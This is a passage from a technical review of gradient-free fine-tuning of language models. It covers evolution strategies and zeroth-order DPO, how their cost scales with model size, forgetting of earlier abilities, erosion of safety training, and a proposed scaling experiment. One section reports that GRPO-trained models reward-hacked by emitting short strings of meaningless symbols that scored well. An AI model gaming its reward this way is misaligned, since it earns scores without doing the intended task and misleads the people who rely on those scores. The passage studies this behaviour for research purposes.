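| Zhang and Ying | No language model | 100 policy parameters | Nothing about language models |

Only ComPO has full results over a range of sizes, and its models come from several families and had different first-order training. It helped models with 3 billion and 9 billion weights, which is some evidence that the training still has at least some benefit as models grow within this range. The gains do not rise or fall steadily with size.

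The settings carried over less well. Chen and colleagues used a perturbation size of 0.0008 for Qwen3-4B-Base but 0.00045 for Gemma-3-4B-it, which has a similar number of weights. No study measures the slowdown factor for preference training at more than one model size, so the scaling exponent can't be estimated.

### Why preferences may be harder than checkable answers

MeZO failed at preference training, although it had succeeded at classification with much larger models. Poor settings may explain the failure, but preference training also has several difficulties of its own.

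With β at 0.1, the DPO loss initially changes by only 0.05 for each unit of change in the difference between the preferred and rejected responses' log-probabilities. Cross-entropy on a single correct answer changes by a full unit for each unit of change in that answer's log-probability. In one of Chen and colleagues' trials with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an update raised the preferred response's log-probability from −46.761 to −46.744 and lowered the rejected one's from −47.410 to −47.411. At the start of DPO, this would lower the loss by about 0.0009. In the 16-bit format that Huang and Galatolo used, neighbouring numbers near the starting loss of 0.693 are about 0.004 apart. A program can compute the loss itself at higher precision, but rounding inside the model can still hide such a small difference.

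Galatolo and colleagues found that their model soon produced incoherent text when the learning rate or perturbation scale was too high, and did not improve when the values were too low. They found it harder to choose between settings than in classification because the improvements were so subtle. Larger batches reduce the noise, and CA-ZODPO's memory savings leave room for them. With sequences of 256 tokens on a 48 GB GPU, it could process 32 pairs at once, while first-order DPO ran out of memory.

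People also disagree about which response is better. If a random quarter of the labels are wrong, the average DPO gradient at the start of training is half as large, because each wrong label reverses its pair's contribution. Training then needs four times as many examples to match the original ratio of signal to sampling noise. This slows first-order training too, so wrong labels in a fixed dataset need not make gradient-free training any slower relative to it. Fresh human ratings are worse for gradient-free training because they add noise directly to the small difference it has to measure.

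Li and colleagues' theory suggests that long responses may also require more perturbations, but existing experiments provide little evidence on this. Galatolo and colleagues limited responses to 53 tokens during training. Huang and Galatolo allowed sequences of up to 2,048 tokens but did not test whether longer responses needed more perturbations.

A lower training loss may not mean better answers. In Huang and Galatolo's experiment, MeZO reached a slightly lower DPO loss than CA-ZODPO at some steps, but the judge clearly preferred CA-ZODPO's answers. This may be because the loss measures only the relative probability of two stored responses, while the judge evaluates new ones. Random movement in the weights could make those new responses worse without raising the loss.

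Reward models have the same weakness. Galatolo and colleagues' trained model translated "testifying against him" into German as "tested against him". The sentence was also ungrammatical, yet it earned one of the higher rewards among their examples. Even if a larger model lowered its DPO loss in as few steps as a small one, so that the slowdown measured by the loss looked constant, its answers could fall further behind those of a model trained with first-order methods.

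## Whether the noise damages other abilities and safety training

A tuned model can reach its target score and still get worse at other things, because a gradient-free update also changes weights that have no effect on that score. Nearly all the evidence comes from evolution strategies (ES), and researchers disagreed about it through much of 2026.

### The random part of an update

In Qiu and colleagues' version of ES, the update is α/*N* times the sum of the *N* perturbations, weighted by their rescaled scores. Take a weight that has no effect on the score. Its *N* random numbers are unrelated to the scores, so the update changes it by a random amount with variance α²/*N*. Over many steps these changes add up to a random walk. After *T* steps, the expected squared length of the change in *d* such weights is

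$$\mathbb{E}\|\theta_T-\theta_0\|^2=\frac{\alpha^2Td}{N}.$$

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, derived this formula and tested it by training Qwen3-4B on four tasks in a row. With their settings (*N* = 30 and α = 0.00075), the formula gives a weight change of length 87 after 100 steps and 173 after 400, and they measured 87.3 and 173.0. GRPO reached similar accuracy with changes of length 1.0 and 1.8. Since the formula treats every weight as irrelevant, the close match means nearly all the movement under ES was random.

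The length of this drift grows with the square root of *d*, but a longer drift need not do more damage. At these settings each weight moves by about 0.0014 in 100 steps, whether the model has a billion weights or a trillion. Write *F* for the matrix of curvatures of the loss on some other ability. As long as that loss is roughly quadratic over the distance, random drift raises it on average by

$$\frac{\alpha^2T}{2N}\,\mathrm{tr}(F).$$

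If the trace grows in proportion to the number of weights, the damage is 667 times as large at a trillion weights as at 1.5 billion. If a fixed number of directions accounts for the whole trace, the damage does not depend on model size. The dispute over how many directions matter therefore applies to every ability the developer wants to keep.

Rescaling the scores also keeps the random steps at full length after the model has stopped improving. MeZO multiplies its perturbation by the measured slope, so its steps shrink as the slope does. All the forgetting studies below use ES with rescaled scores, so their drift measurements do not apply directly to MeZO or to gradient-free DPO.

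### Why reward can rise and then fall

Random drift can eventually lower the target score too. Liang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 100 GSM8K problems for 500 steps with fixed settings. The reward rose and then declined, and when it peaked and how far it fell both varied with the population size. They measured reward on the training problems, so overfitting cannot explain the decline.

Their explanation uses a quadratic reward. Suppose a direction has curvature *h*. Each step shrinks the distance to the best point by a factor of 1 − α*h* and adds a random amount with variance *s*². In a steep direction, the model improves quickly and then stops improving. In a shallow direction the pull back towards the best point is weak, so noise builds up for much longer. For a small learning rate, the reward lost to noise in each direction approaches

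$$\tfrac12 h\cdot\frac{s^2}{2\alpha h}=\frac{s^2}{4\alpha},$$

which does not depend on *h*. Shallow directions end up costing as much as steep ones, only later. Liang and colleagues simulated 16 directions with curvature 1 and 112 with curvature 0.05. The shallow directions take about 20 times as long to reach their limit, and together they finally cost seven times as much as the steep ones.

The eventual loss of reward depends on how many directions have any curvature, so a low effective rank does not limit it. A larger model would avoid the loss only if its extra directions were completely flat or if training stopped early enough. Liang and colleagues suggest stopping near the peak, or reducing the noise during training by using larger populations or smaller perturbations.

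They also saw a rise and fall under GRPO, although those runs were noisier. GRPO's noise comes from sampling responses, and GRPO moves the weights a far shorter distance than ES does, so the same mechanism may not explain both declines. Not every ES run declines within a few hundred steps. In Hoy and colleagues' single-task runs, test accuracy was higher after 300 steps than after 100 on all four tasks.

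### Catastrophic forgetting and the reply

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a neural network learns a new task. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (January 2026) reported it in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* for Qwen2.5-1.5B trained on Countdown with evolution strategies. The model came close to its best Countdown score after about 200 steps. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations of a text, kept falling afterwards and ended about 10% below its peak. HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable when the model was trained with GRPO instead.

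Abdi and colleagues attributed the forgetting to the size and spread of the updates. After 500 steps, the ES model had moved about a thousand times as far from its original weights as the GRPO model. GRPO changed about 95% of weights by less than a millionth, while ES changed most weights by more than that. Drift and forgetting both increased over time in these runs, but that does not show that one caused the other. The experiment also tracked only one earlier ability in one model.

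Qiu and several of his co-authors replied in May with *Overcoming Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning with Evolution Strategies* (Schweighofer, Hayes and colleagues, 2026), which accepts that ES causes more forgetting than GRPO on average but describes the effect as drift that can reverse. In one run of Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown, HellaSwag accuracy fell by 8 points in the first 300 steps and then recovered fully. But recovery was unreliable, and over three runs the final HellaSwag score averaged 8.2 points below the original, with a standard deviation of 9.0.

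The stronger evidence comes from changing the amount of noise. A larger population and anchored weight decay both shorten the random walk. Anchored weight decay pulls the weights slightly back towards their original values after each update. The table gives changes in accuracy after training on Countdown, averaged over three runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

| ES setting | Countdown | Average of six other tasks |
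|---|---|---|
| Population 30 | +45.3 | −5.2 (4.7) |
| Population 128 | +48.6 | −0.6 (1.9) |
| Population 256 | +48.4 | +0.3 (1.8) |
| Population 30, anchored (absolute penalty) | +44.3 | −0.9 (0.6) |
| Population 30, anchored (squared penalty) | +43.8 | −1.0 (2.4) |

Both remedies reduced the average forgetting, which supports the random walk as its cause, though three runs per setting leave considerable uncertainty. Going from 30 to 128 copies also cut the length of the drift by about half, consistent with the formula. Anchoring requires much less computation than a larger population. It needs a copy of the original weights, but this can be stored in ordinary memory instead of on the GPU, and the run takes only 1 to 2% longer.

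Forgetting also depended on the task. Schweighofer and colleagues found little average forgetting under ES when they trained on GSM8K or on ProofWriter, a set of logic problems. Gradient-based training can also cause forgetting, since training on ProofWriter with GRPO considerably reduced accuracy on GSM8K.

Training in several stages erodes earlier abilities more with ES than with GRPO. After four tasks, Hoy and colleagues' ES-trained Qwen3-4B model had lost 3.7 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while the GRPO-trained model had gained 0.8. They used 100 steps per task because 300 caused pronounced losses on earlier tasks. In a single run with Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy on Countdown fell from 37.4% just after ES training on that task to 20.3% after three more tasks. With GRPO, it rose from 37.8% to 40.3%. Developers who put preference training between other stages would face this problem.

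### Distance from the base model and reward hacking

Qiu and colleagues had earlier found that ES changed a model's behaviour less than GRPO did. In their short-answer experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, they measured the KL divergence from the original model, which is zero if two models give every output the same probability and grows as they differ. ES with one setting reached a reward of 0.919 at a divergence of 0.81, while a GRPO run with a similar reward of 0.911 had a divergence of 1.59, even though only the GRPO objective included a penalty for diverging.

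GRPO with a weak penalty or none sometimes produced strings of meaningless symbols, which scored well because they were short. This is reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing what the score is meant to measure. Qiu and colleagues saw none under ES. They suggest that ES is less prone to it because ES maximizes the average reward of many perturbed models, so a trick that works only at one precise setting of the weights adds little to that average. ES could still exploit a broader flaw, such as a reward model that scores long answers too highly, because the exploit would still work after small changes to the weights. The test also covered only one model and one simple reward.

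A model can show low divergence on the training task and still forget other abilities. Qiu and colleagues measured divergence on held-out prompts of the kind they trained on, while Hoy and colleagues also measured it on other tasks. In their experiments, training on Countdown changed the model's Countdown outputs less under ES than under GRPO (a median of 0.20 against 0.38). But when they then trained the model on mathematics, its outputs on chemistry questions shifted by 0.31 under ES and only 0.01 under GRPO. Schweighofer and colleagues found the same pattern with a population of 30, but larger populations reduced off-task divergence to roughly GRPO's level.

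### More varied answers than GRPO

A model can also lose abilities if training makes its answers too uniform. GRPO tends to concentrate probability on responses that already succeed, which raises the chance that a single answer is right but can make rarer correct solutions disappear. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (August 2026) compared evolution strategies with GRPO at equal compute. The table shows how often one sampled answer was right and, after the slash, how often at least one of 32 was right. Scores for the first three models, which were trained on GSM8K, are averages over six tasks. Scores for the last, which was trained on harder mathematics, are averages over four mathematics tests.

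| Model | Untuned | GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0 / 80.2 | 42.9 / 79.9 | 41.5 / 80.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.1 / 78.6 | 47.1 / 77.0 | 45.9 / 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.1 / 83.0 | 61.0 / 81.5 | 59.6 / 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 47.7 / 77.4 | 52.9 / 78.0 | 49.9 / 78.9 |

GRPO did better when the model gave one answer per question, and ES did better when it gave 32. Part of ES's advantage with 32 answers may come from more varied guessing. GPQA, one of the six tasks, has four options per question, so 32 random guesses would almost always include the right one. GPQA accounts for nearly half of the gain from ES on the Llama model. Guessing helps less on the mathematics tests, where ES led GRPO by only 0.9 points.

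The study also disputes the link between long drift and forgetting. Its ES models moved 41 to 44 times as far as its GRPO models, yet they largely kept their accuracy on tasks outside training. Undoing the smallest weight changes, which made up over 90% of the changes in most of the models, left the target score about the same, so most of the movement was unnecessary for the task. However, the study used only a handful of benchmarks to check whether the movement harmed anything else.

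### Would random changes miss the safety training?

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken those refusals. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, start from an argument for why this should be rare. Suppose safety depends on a few sensitive directions, and fine-tuning moves the weights a short distance *D* in a random direction. Then on average only a tiny share of the movement lies in the sensitive directions, and the expected damage is

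$$\frac{D^2}{2d}\,\mathrm{tr}(F),$$

where *F* now describes the curvature of the safety behaviour. With *D* and the trace fixed, a larger model is safer.

The theorem assumes that the update has no structure and that the curvature stays the same throughout training. Springer and colleagues reject both assumptions for gradient-based fine-tuning. They argue that even if the gradient starts at right angles to the sensitive directions, it can turn towards them as the weights change.

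The random part of an ES update fits the first assumption much better, but it does not keep *D* fixed, because the drift lengthens as the model grows. Substituting the random walk's squared length, α²*Td*/*N*, for *D*² cancels the *d* and gives back the earlier formula for damage, so model size no longer offers protection. The useful part of the update follows the gradient of the averaged reward, so it could turn towards the sensitive directions just as gradient-based training does.

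The damage could still be small. If safety depended on 200 directions, 100 of Hoy and colleagues' steps would move the model by only about 0.02 within them, at any model size. But the number of sensitive directions is uncertain. Springer and colleagues cite a study in which removing a particular 3% of the weights destroyed a model's safety behaviour, while removing a random 3% had a negligible effect. The second result is reassuring about random changes, but 3% of a trillion weights is 30 billion, and larger models would be more vulnerable if the number of sensitive weights grew with model size.

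In the paper's own measurements, a few directions dominated the curvature of safe responses, but the measurements used only 100 responses. If each response supplied one gradient, at most 100 directions could have shown any curvature, regardless of how many matter.

### What has been measured across sizes

The best evidence on model size is about forgetting. Schweighofer and colleagues compared Qwen models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights and found no significant difference in forgetting, but their results varied so widely between tasks that they could have missed a moderate trend. Across all their models, the median change on earlier tasks was −2.5 points for ES and +0.3 for GRPO.

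In the August study, single-answer accuracy under ES on the five tasks other than GSM8K changed by an average of +0.1 points in the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model and −0.5 points in the 7-billion-weight one. The larger model did not learn much (its GSM8K accuracy went from 91.8% to 91.0%), so this is weak evidence that larger models keep their abilities while learning. The drift, as a share of the length of the original weights, was 1.9% in the smaller model and 3.7% in the larger one, perhaps because individual weights are smaller in the larger model.

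Liang and colleagues showed the rise and fall of reward only at 1.5 billion weights, and Qiu and colleagues tested reward hacking only at 7 billion. None of these experiments used a model with more than 7 billion weights.

There is even less evidence on safety behaviour. Springer and colleagues measured harmful answers after fine-tuning models of 1.7 and 3 billion weights on several datasets, some of them harmless. Every dataset made the models more harmful, but all the training used gradients. Schweighofer and colleagues leave the effect of ES on safety to future work. Other gradient-free experiments have trained models for related behaviour. Cognizant AI Lab's *What Evolution Strategies for LLM Fine-Tuning Unlocked* (2026) describes using ES to make models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights less confident in their wrong answers, and Guo and colleagues selected their adapters partly for harmlessness.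 These experiments do not show whether such behaviour would survive training on something else.

Refusals may or may not survive gradient-free training on an unrelated task, and no one appears to have published a test of this at any model size. The closest existing test measures instruction-following, which models also learn after pretraining. In Hoy and colleagues' four-task experiment, the IFEval score rose by 2.2 points under ES and fell by 1.3 under GRPO, the reverse of the result on general knowledge.

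## What experiments and theory would settle the question

No published study has trained several sizes of one model on the same preference data both with and without gradients. Such an experiment would settle most of the dispute, because the three positions predict different values for one number, the scaling exponent. If *S*(*d*) is the slowdown factor for a model with *d* weights, the exponent *a* satisfies

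$$S(d)=S(d_0)\left(\frac{d}{d_0}\right)^{a},$$

so doubling the number of weights multiplies the slowdown by $2^a$. The table shows what this means for a developer who goes from 1.5 billion to a trillion weights. It assumes that 20,000 gradient-free steps match 625 first-order steps at the smaller size, that first-order training needs 625 steps at both sizes, and that a first-order step costs as much as three forward passes.

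| Exponent | Slowdown multiplied by | Gradient-free steps at 1 trillion weights | Computation relative to first-order training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20,000 | 21 times |
| 0.25 | 5 | 102,000 | 108 times |
| 0.5 | 26 | 516,000 | 550 times |
| 1 | 667 | 13 million | 14,000 times |

Existing runs already make an exponent of 1 unlikely. To be useful to a developer, the experiment also has to distinguish 0 from 0.25, because even with an exponent of 0.25 the run takes over a hundred times as much compute as first-order training.

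### Why one to two billion weights is too short a range

On a plot with logarithmic axes, a power law is a straight line whose slope is the exponent. Suppose researchers measure the slowdown at *n* model sizes and fit a line. Write $x_i$ for the natural logarithms of the sizes, $\bar x$ for their mean, $x_0$ for the logarithm of the target size and *s* for the noise in each measurement (0.2 for 20%). The standard error of the predicted logarithm of the slowdown is

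$$s\,\sqrt{\frac1n+\frac{(x_0-\bar x)^2}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}} .$$

Extrapolating a power law from models with 0.5, 1 and 2 billion weights to one with a trillion gives a standard error of 1.41 in the natural log of the predicted value. Two standard errors correspond to a factor of about 17 in either direction. Using five sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion weights, evenly spaced on a log scale, reduces that factor to about 2. It also reduces the standard error of the exponent from 0.20 to 0.06. With only the three small models, a measured exponent of 0 would be compatible with a true exponent anywhere from −0.4 to 0.4.

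These figures depend on knowing that the noise is 20%. If the researchers had to estimate the noise from the scatter of three points around their line, the 95% range would extend by a factor of tens of millions in each direction. They therefore need several runs with different random seeds at each model size.

Repeated runs can also partly make up for a short range of model sizes. About 17 runs at each of the three small sizes would narrow the prediction to a factor of 2, using roughly 20% more computation than single runs at the five sizes. But all of these calculations assume that one power law holds from the smallest model to a trillion weights, and repeating small runs doesn't test that assumption.

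Suppose 200 directions are sharp, every other direction has one hundred-millionth of their curvature, and the slowdown equals the effective rank. The slowdown is then 205 at 0.5 billion weights, 220 at 2 billion, 520 at 32 billion and 10,200 at a trillion. Extrapolating a line fitted to the three small sizes gives about 300 at a trillion weights, and a line fitted to the five sizes that span a wider range gives about 920. Noise of 20% would hide the bend, because all five points lie within 20% of the fitted line.

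### Lessons from predicting large training runs

Long extrapolations sometimes work. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. OpenAI fitted a power law plus a constant and made the prediction shortly after the large run began, without using any of that run's results. Some abilities were harder to predict. For example, earlier models had done worse on a task called hindsight neglect as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

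The best-known failure concerns how large a model should be for a given amount of computation. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the best size grows with computation to the power of 0.73. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put the exponent near 0.5. When computation increases a thousandfold, the best size grows 155-fold under the first exponent and 32-fold under the second.

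*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) traced the disagreement to three causes. The earlier study had left out the computation in the output layer, raised the learning rate too slowly at the start of small runs, and not adjusted the optimiser's settings for each model size. Each error affected small and large models differently, so it changed the slope of the fitted line. A gradient-free experiment that reused one learning rate at every size would risk the same mistake.

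Published error margins can also be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, re-examined one of Hoffmann and colleagues' fits and found confidence intervals so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 training runs, when the original fit had probably used fewer than 500.

Tuning at every size takes a lot of compute, so developers of first-order training look for rules that transfer settings from small models to large ones. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) rescaled initial weights and learning rates with layer width in *Tensor Programs V*, so that the best settings stayed nearly the same as the model grew. They tuned a model with 40 million weights and used its settings for one with 6.7 billion. The tuning took 7% as much compute as the large run. A later scheme, CompleteP, is meant to transfer settings across both depth and width.

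The rules for scaling hyperparameters with model size concern steps that follow a gradient. But a gradient-free step is almost entirely random movement, and its perturbation scale needs a separate rule. Researchers could tune the hyperparameters fully at the two or three smallest model sizes, derive a rule, and check it with a small search at the next size before relying on it.

### The experiment

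Qwen2.5 is a convenient family because it has base models with about 0.5, 1.5, 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion weights. Researchers would give each model the same supervised fine-tuning, then train copies on the same preference pairs with first-order DPO, MeZO and one method that searches an activation subspace, such as CA-ZODPO. They would hold back the 72-billion-weight model for a later test.

The main result at each model size is the number of forward passes a method needs to reach a fixed share of the first-order gain. For example, if tuned first-order DPO lowers the loss on held-out pairs from 0.69 to 0.59, a run reaches half of that gain at a loss of 0.64. The slowdown is the number of passes the gradient-free run needs to reach that loss, divided by the number first-order training needs. Using a share of the gain accounts for differences in how much each model can improve. Counting passes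 instead of steps keeps the comparison fair if the best population size changes with model size, or if a method uses an extra pass, as CA-ZODPO does. When the number of passes per step is fixed, counting passes changes the slowdown by a constant factor, so the exponent stays the same.

The experiment should report the exponent for several shares, such as 25%, 50% and 80%. Early gains may come from a few steep directions and later ones from many shallow directions, so a method could keep pace at first and fall behind later. The analysis should include runs that never reach the target, as lower limits on the slowdown. If large models failed more often, leaving these runs out would make the exponent look smaller than it is.

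The experiments also need a judge to compare answers, because a lower DPO loss doesn't guarantee better responses, but these judgments are too noisy to be the main measure. In Huang and Galatolo's experiment, first-order DPO beat the SFT model by 8.2 points on 500 prompts. If a lead of that size builds up over five doublings of training, a 20% change in the number of passes moves it by only about 0.4 points. Measuring one checkpoint that precisely would take about 25,000 prompts, three times the size of the HH-RLHF test set. A judge can still compare the finished models to show whether the quality gap at equal loss widens with model size.

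The design of Li and colleagues' film-review test would help explain any difference. They started gradient-free and first-order training from the same model and tracked the probabilities it gave individual reviews' labels over 200 steps. For preference data, the same plots could track the log-probabilities of preferred and rejected responses separately. They would show whether gradient-free training follows the same path as first-order training more slowly or takes a different one.

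Both methods should get equally thorough tuning. Huang and Galatolo searched learning rates only from 0.000002 to 0.00001, a factor of 5. If the exponent were 1, the best gradient-free learning rate could fall 64-fold between 0.5 and 32 billion weights, so the search range has to shift with model size. Momentum, which carries part of each update over to the next, needs less attention, because Huang and Galatolo's training curves were similar with values of 0 and 0.3. Using a single momentum value would cut their 144 combinations to 36.

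The experiment is affordable, at roughly 5,000 GPU-hours. This covers four seeds at each of the five smaller sizes, 36 short tuning runs per size at a tenth of the full length, and four runs at 72 billion weights. The estimate assumes 20,000 MeZO steps per full run, batches of 128 pairs, 500 tokens per response, and a GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations per second. Under these assumptions, one run at 32 billion weights takes about 230 GPU-hours. The total would be much higher if the slowdown grew quickly with model size. But if 20,000 steps were enough at 0.5 billion weights and the 32-billion-weight model was still far from its target after several times as many, that would already answer the main question.

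Before starting the 72-billion-weight runs, the researchers should publish their predicted slowdown and its error range. If averaging four seeds reduces the noise from 20% to 10%, the 95% range is a factor of about 1.3 either way. In the example with the hidden bend, the fitted line predicts about 520 and the true value is 920, well outside that range. With one seed per size, the range would be a factor of about 1.7, and the test could easily miss the bend.

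### Measuring effective rank

Curvature measurements would show why the exponent has its value. Calculating the effective rank requires only the sum of the curvatures and the largest curvature, and recent software makes both practical to estimate.

Hutchinson's method estimates the sum of the curvatures by averaging $z^{\top}Hz$ over *m* random vectors *z*, where *H* is the Hessian. If no curvature is negative, the relative error is at most about $\sqrt{2/(mr)}$, where *r* is the effective rank. With a rank of 200, ten vectors give the sum to within about 3%, and a higher rank makes the estimate more accurate.

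The Lanczos method finds the largest curvature. It starts with a random vector and multiplies it by *H*, which stretches the vector most along the sharpest directions. It then removes the part that lies along the vectors it already has, rescales the rest to length 1 and repeats. The overlaps and lengths computed along the way form a small matrix with one row per step, whose eigenvalues approximate the extreme curvatures of the full model. About 20 steps are often enough to estimate the largest curvature.

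The computer never has to store *H* itself. For a vector *v* of length 1,

$$Hv\approx\frac{\nabla L(\theta+\epsilon v)-\nabla L(\theta-\epsilon v)}{2\epsilon},$$

which takes two ordinary gradient computations. One more product, with the normalised gradient as *v*, gives κ, the curvature along the gradient. Some 30 products therefore give the slowdown that the earlier one-step formula predicts, 2 + tr(*H*)/κ, before any gradient-free training. Comparing this prediction with the measured slowdown at each size would test the theory directly, ideally with plain SGD as an extra baseline because the formula does not describe Adam.

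*Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* reports that one Hessian-vector product on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model took 9.4 seconds on eight GPUs, for a batch of 64 sequences of 1,024 tokens. At that speed, 30 products over a thousand preference pairs would take about two and a half hours.

Several details could spoil the measurement.

- Step size. With a model of 160 million weights, the same study found clear outlying curvatures for ε between 0.0001 and 0.001. At 0.00001 and at 0.01 the result looked like that of a random matrix.
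- Precision. Spread over 1.4 billion weights, an ε of 0.001 changes a typical weight by about 0.00000003. Rounding would erase this in 16-bit weights, so the weights need 32 bits.
- Layers. Researchers can add up the sums of curvatures from separate layers, but they cannot find the largest curvature that way. When the study ignored the interactions between layers in a 1.3-billion-weight coding model during fine-tuning, the error was larger than the quantity itself.
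- Negative curvature. It lowers the sum and can make the effective rank look small. Researchers should also report the Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation to the Hessian that has no negative curvatures.
- Amount of data. The number of preference pairs limits how many directions can show curvature in that matrix, so the measurement should use more and more pairs until the ratio stops changing.

The full list of curvatures is much harder to get. Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, ran 1,200 Lanczos steps on a language model with 168 million weights during pretraining. By their rule of thumb, *m* steps can resolve curvatures down to about 1/*m*² of the largest, so 1,200 steps reach below one millionth and 10 steps reach only one hundredth. Their run had to store every vector, which took about 750 GB and would take about 150 TB for a model with 32 billion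 weights.

Their results are a reason not to assume that the effective rank is constant. Beyond the largest few thousand curvatures, the *i*-th largest was roughly proportional to $i^{-0.65}$ for the Hessian and $i^{-0.96}$ for the Gauss–Newton matrix. If these patterns held for all the curvatures of every model, the effective rank of the Hessian would grow with the number of weights to the power of 0.35, from about 4,700 at 1.5 billion weights to 45,000 at a trillion. The effective rank of the Gauss–Newton matrix would rise by only about half over the same range.

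This result comes from one small model in pretraining, and the pattern may differ for preference losses. The largest curvatures also behaved differently from the rest. At small and medium batch sizes, the number of these large curvatures roughly matched the vocabulary size, which doesn't have to grow with model size.

Meterez and colleagues also tested whether measured curvature predicts training. At several points in pretraining, they replaced the loss with a quadratic approximation and continued training on that. Approximations made early in pretraining failed almost immediately, but those made 90% of the way through predicted the fall in the true loss to within 10% for another 6% to 10% of the training budget. Fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model, so it makes sense to measure curvature at that starting point, but researchers should repeat the measurement during fine-tuning.

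Liang and colleagues' existing estimates across model sizes need clarification. The effective ranks they plot are around one hundred-millionth, so they cannot be counts of directions. If they are shares of the number of weights, the count may have grown even though the share fell, because the largest model had 14 times as many weights as the smallest and the share fell by a smaller factor. A new measurement should report the sum of the curvatures and the largest curvature separately.

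### What else to record at each size

The exponent can also be estimated from the best learning rates. In the one-step calculation, the best first-order learning rate divided by the best gradient-free one equals the slowdown. If that ratio grows 8-fold between 0.5 and 32 billion weights, the exponent is about 0.5. If this estimate clearly differs from the one based on the training curves, that would suggest that the tuning was poor or that the one-step theory doesn't describe the run.

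For subspace methods, choosing the best rank matters as much as choosing the best learning rate. The highest rank that Huang and Galatolo tried, 8, was among the steadiest, so larger models need a search that extends well beyond it. Cheng and colleagues offer a formula for predicting how many dimensions a fixed random subspace needs. It uses the largest curvatures, the sum of the remaining curvatures, and the path from the starting weights to a trial solution. The first-order run in this experiment would supply that solution, but the formula would need changes for subspaces taken from activations.

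Researchers should also check that the arithmetic is precise enough to measure the loss differences the method depends on. They could evaluate a sample of perturbations in both 16-bit and 32-bit precision, then compare the disagreement between formats with the typical difference between the two perturbed losses. The best perturbation size ε balances rounding error against the error from curvature changes. It is proportional to the cube root of the rounding error, so it is about 30 times larger in the 16-bit format bfloat16 than in 32-bit arithmetic. If larger models also have smaller loss differences, rounding could slow their training in a way that looks like an effect of dimension.

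Forgetting has varied widely between tasks in earlier work, so the experiment should test general knowledge, instruction-following and refusals of dangerous requests. It should compare models that have achieved the same share of the gain from first-order fine-tuning. If they were compared after the same number of steps instead, a method that had learned less could appear to cause less forgetting only because it had changed the model less.

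### Mixture-of-experts models

Results from ordinary (dense) models may not apply to the largest models, many of which are mixture-of-experts models. In these, each layer contains many alternative blocks of weights, called experts. A small network called a router scores each expert and sends each token to the few with the highest scores, so most of the weights are unused for any one token.

A perturbation can change which experts the router picks. If a router receives 4,096 activations with a typical size of 1, and ε is 0.001, perturbing the router's own weights shifts the difference between two experts' scores by about 0.09. If the last expert chosen leads the next one by less than that, the two may swap places. The loss then jumps, and dividing by 2ε multiplies the jump by 500.

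Backpropagation treats the choice of experts as fixed, so its gradients leave out the jumps in loss that occur when a perturbation changes that choice. Gradient-free training includes these jumps, which could be pure noise or could help it find better routing. Researchers can test this by recording the unperturbed model's choices and forcing both perturbed copies to use them. If training improves, the jumps were mostly harmful.

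It is also unclear whether the slowdown would depend on a model's total weights or only on those active for each token. OpenAI's two open-weight models are useful for testing this because both use four experts per token in each layer. The larger has about 117 billion weights in total and 5.1 billion active per token, and the smaller has 21 billion and 3.6 billion. The slowdown would be 5.6 times as large in the larger model if it were proportional to total weights, but only 1.4 times as large if it were proportional to active weights. A few runs could be enough to distinguish these, even with 20% noise.

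### The missing theory

Experiments on models with up to 72 billion weights cannot rule out different results at a trillion, but a theorem could if it bounded how fast the effective rank of a preference loss can grow with model size. The existing effective-rank theorem assumes that the rank is low, so someone would still need to derive a low rank from properties of the data and the pretrained model.

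DPO offers a possible starting point. For preference pair *i*, let $\Delta_i$ be the margin before multiplication by β, and let $u_i$ be its gradient with respect to the weights. At the start of training, every margin is zero, and differentiating the loss twice gives

$$H=\frac{\beta^2}{4}\,\mathbb{E}\left[u_iu_i^{\top}\right]-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla^2\Delta_i\right].$$

Each pair adds only one direction to the first term. Its effective rank therefore can't exceed the number of pairs, about 160,000 for HH-RLHF, however large the model is. A tighter limit comes from comparing the sum of its curvatures with its curvature along the average gradient:

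$$r\le\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|u_i\|^2}{\|\mathbb{E}\,u_i\|^2}.$$

If the gradients have equal lengths, the right-hand side is 1 divided by the average cosine between them, so an average cosine of 0.001 limits the rank to 1,000. This makes the question about model size easier to study. Researchers can use ordinary backpropagation on existing models to measure whether the gradients for different preference pairs become more alike or closer to perpendicular as models grow.

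Wrong labels do not change the first term, because swapping the two responses reverses the sign of $u_i$ and leaves $u_iu_i^{\top}$ the same. But if a random quarter of the labels are wrong, the average gradient halves and the limit becomes four times as loose. A theorem that covers label noise would need a sharper argument, and for fresh human ratings it would also have to include the noise in each comparison.

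The second term is the main obstacle. With β at 0.1, its coefficient is 20 times that of the first, and the number of pairs doesn't limit its rank. The contributions of the preferred and rejected responses partly cancel, but a proof would have to show that they keep cancelling as the model grows. The proof would also have to hold after the margins have moved away from zero.

The theory must allow for perturbations of realistic size as well. With a finite ε, the two-point estimate does not average to the gradient of the loss *L*. To leading order, it averages to the gradient of

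$$L+\tfrac12\,\epsilon^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H).$$

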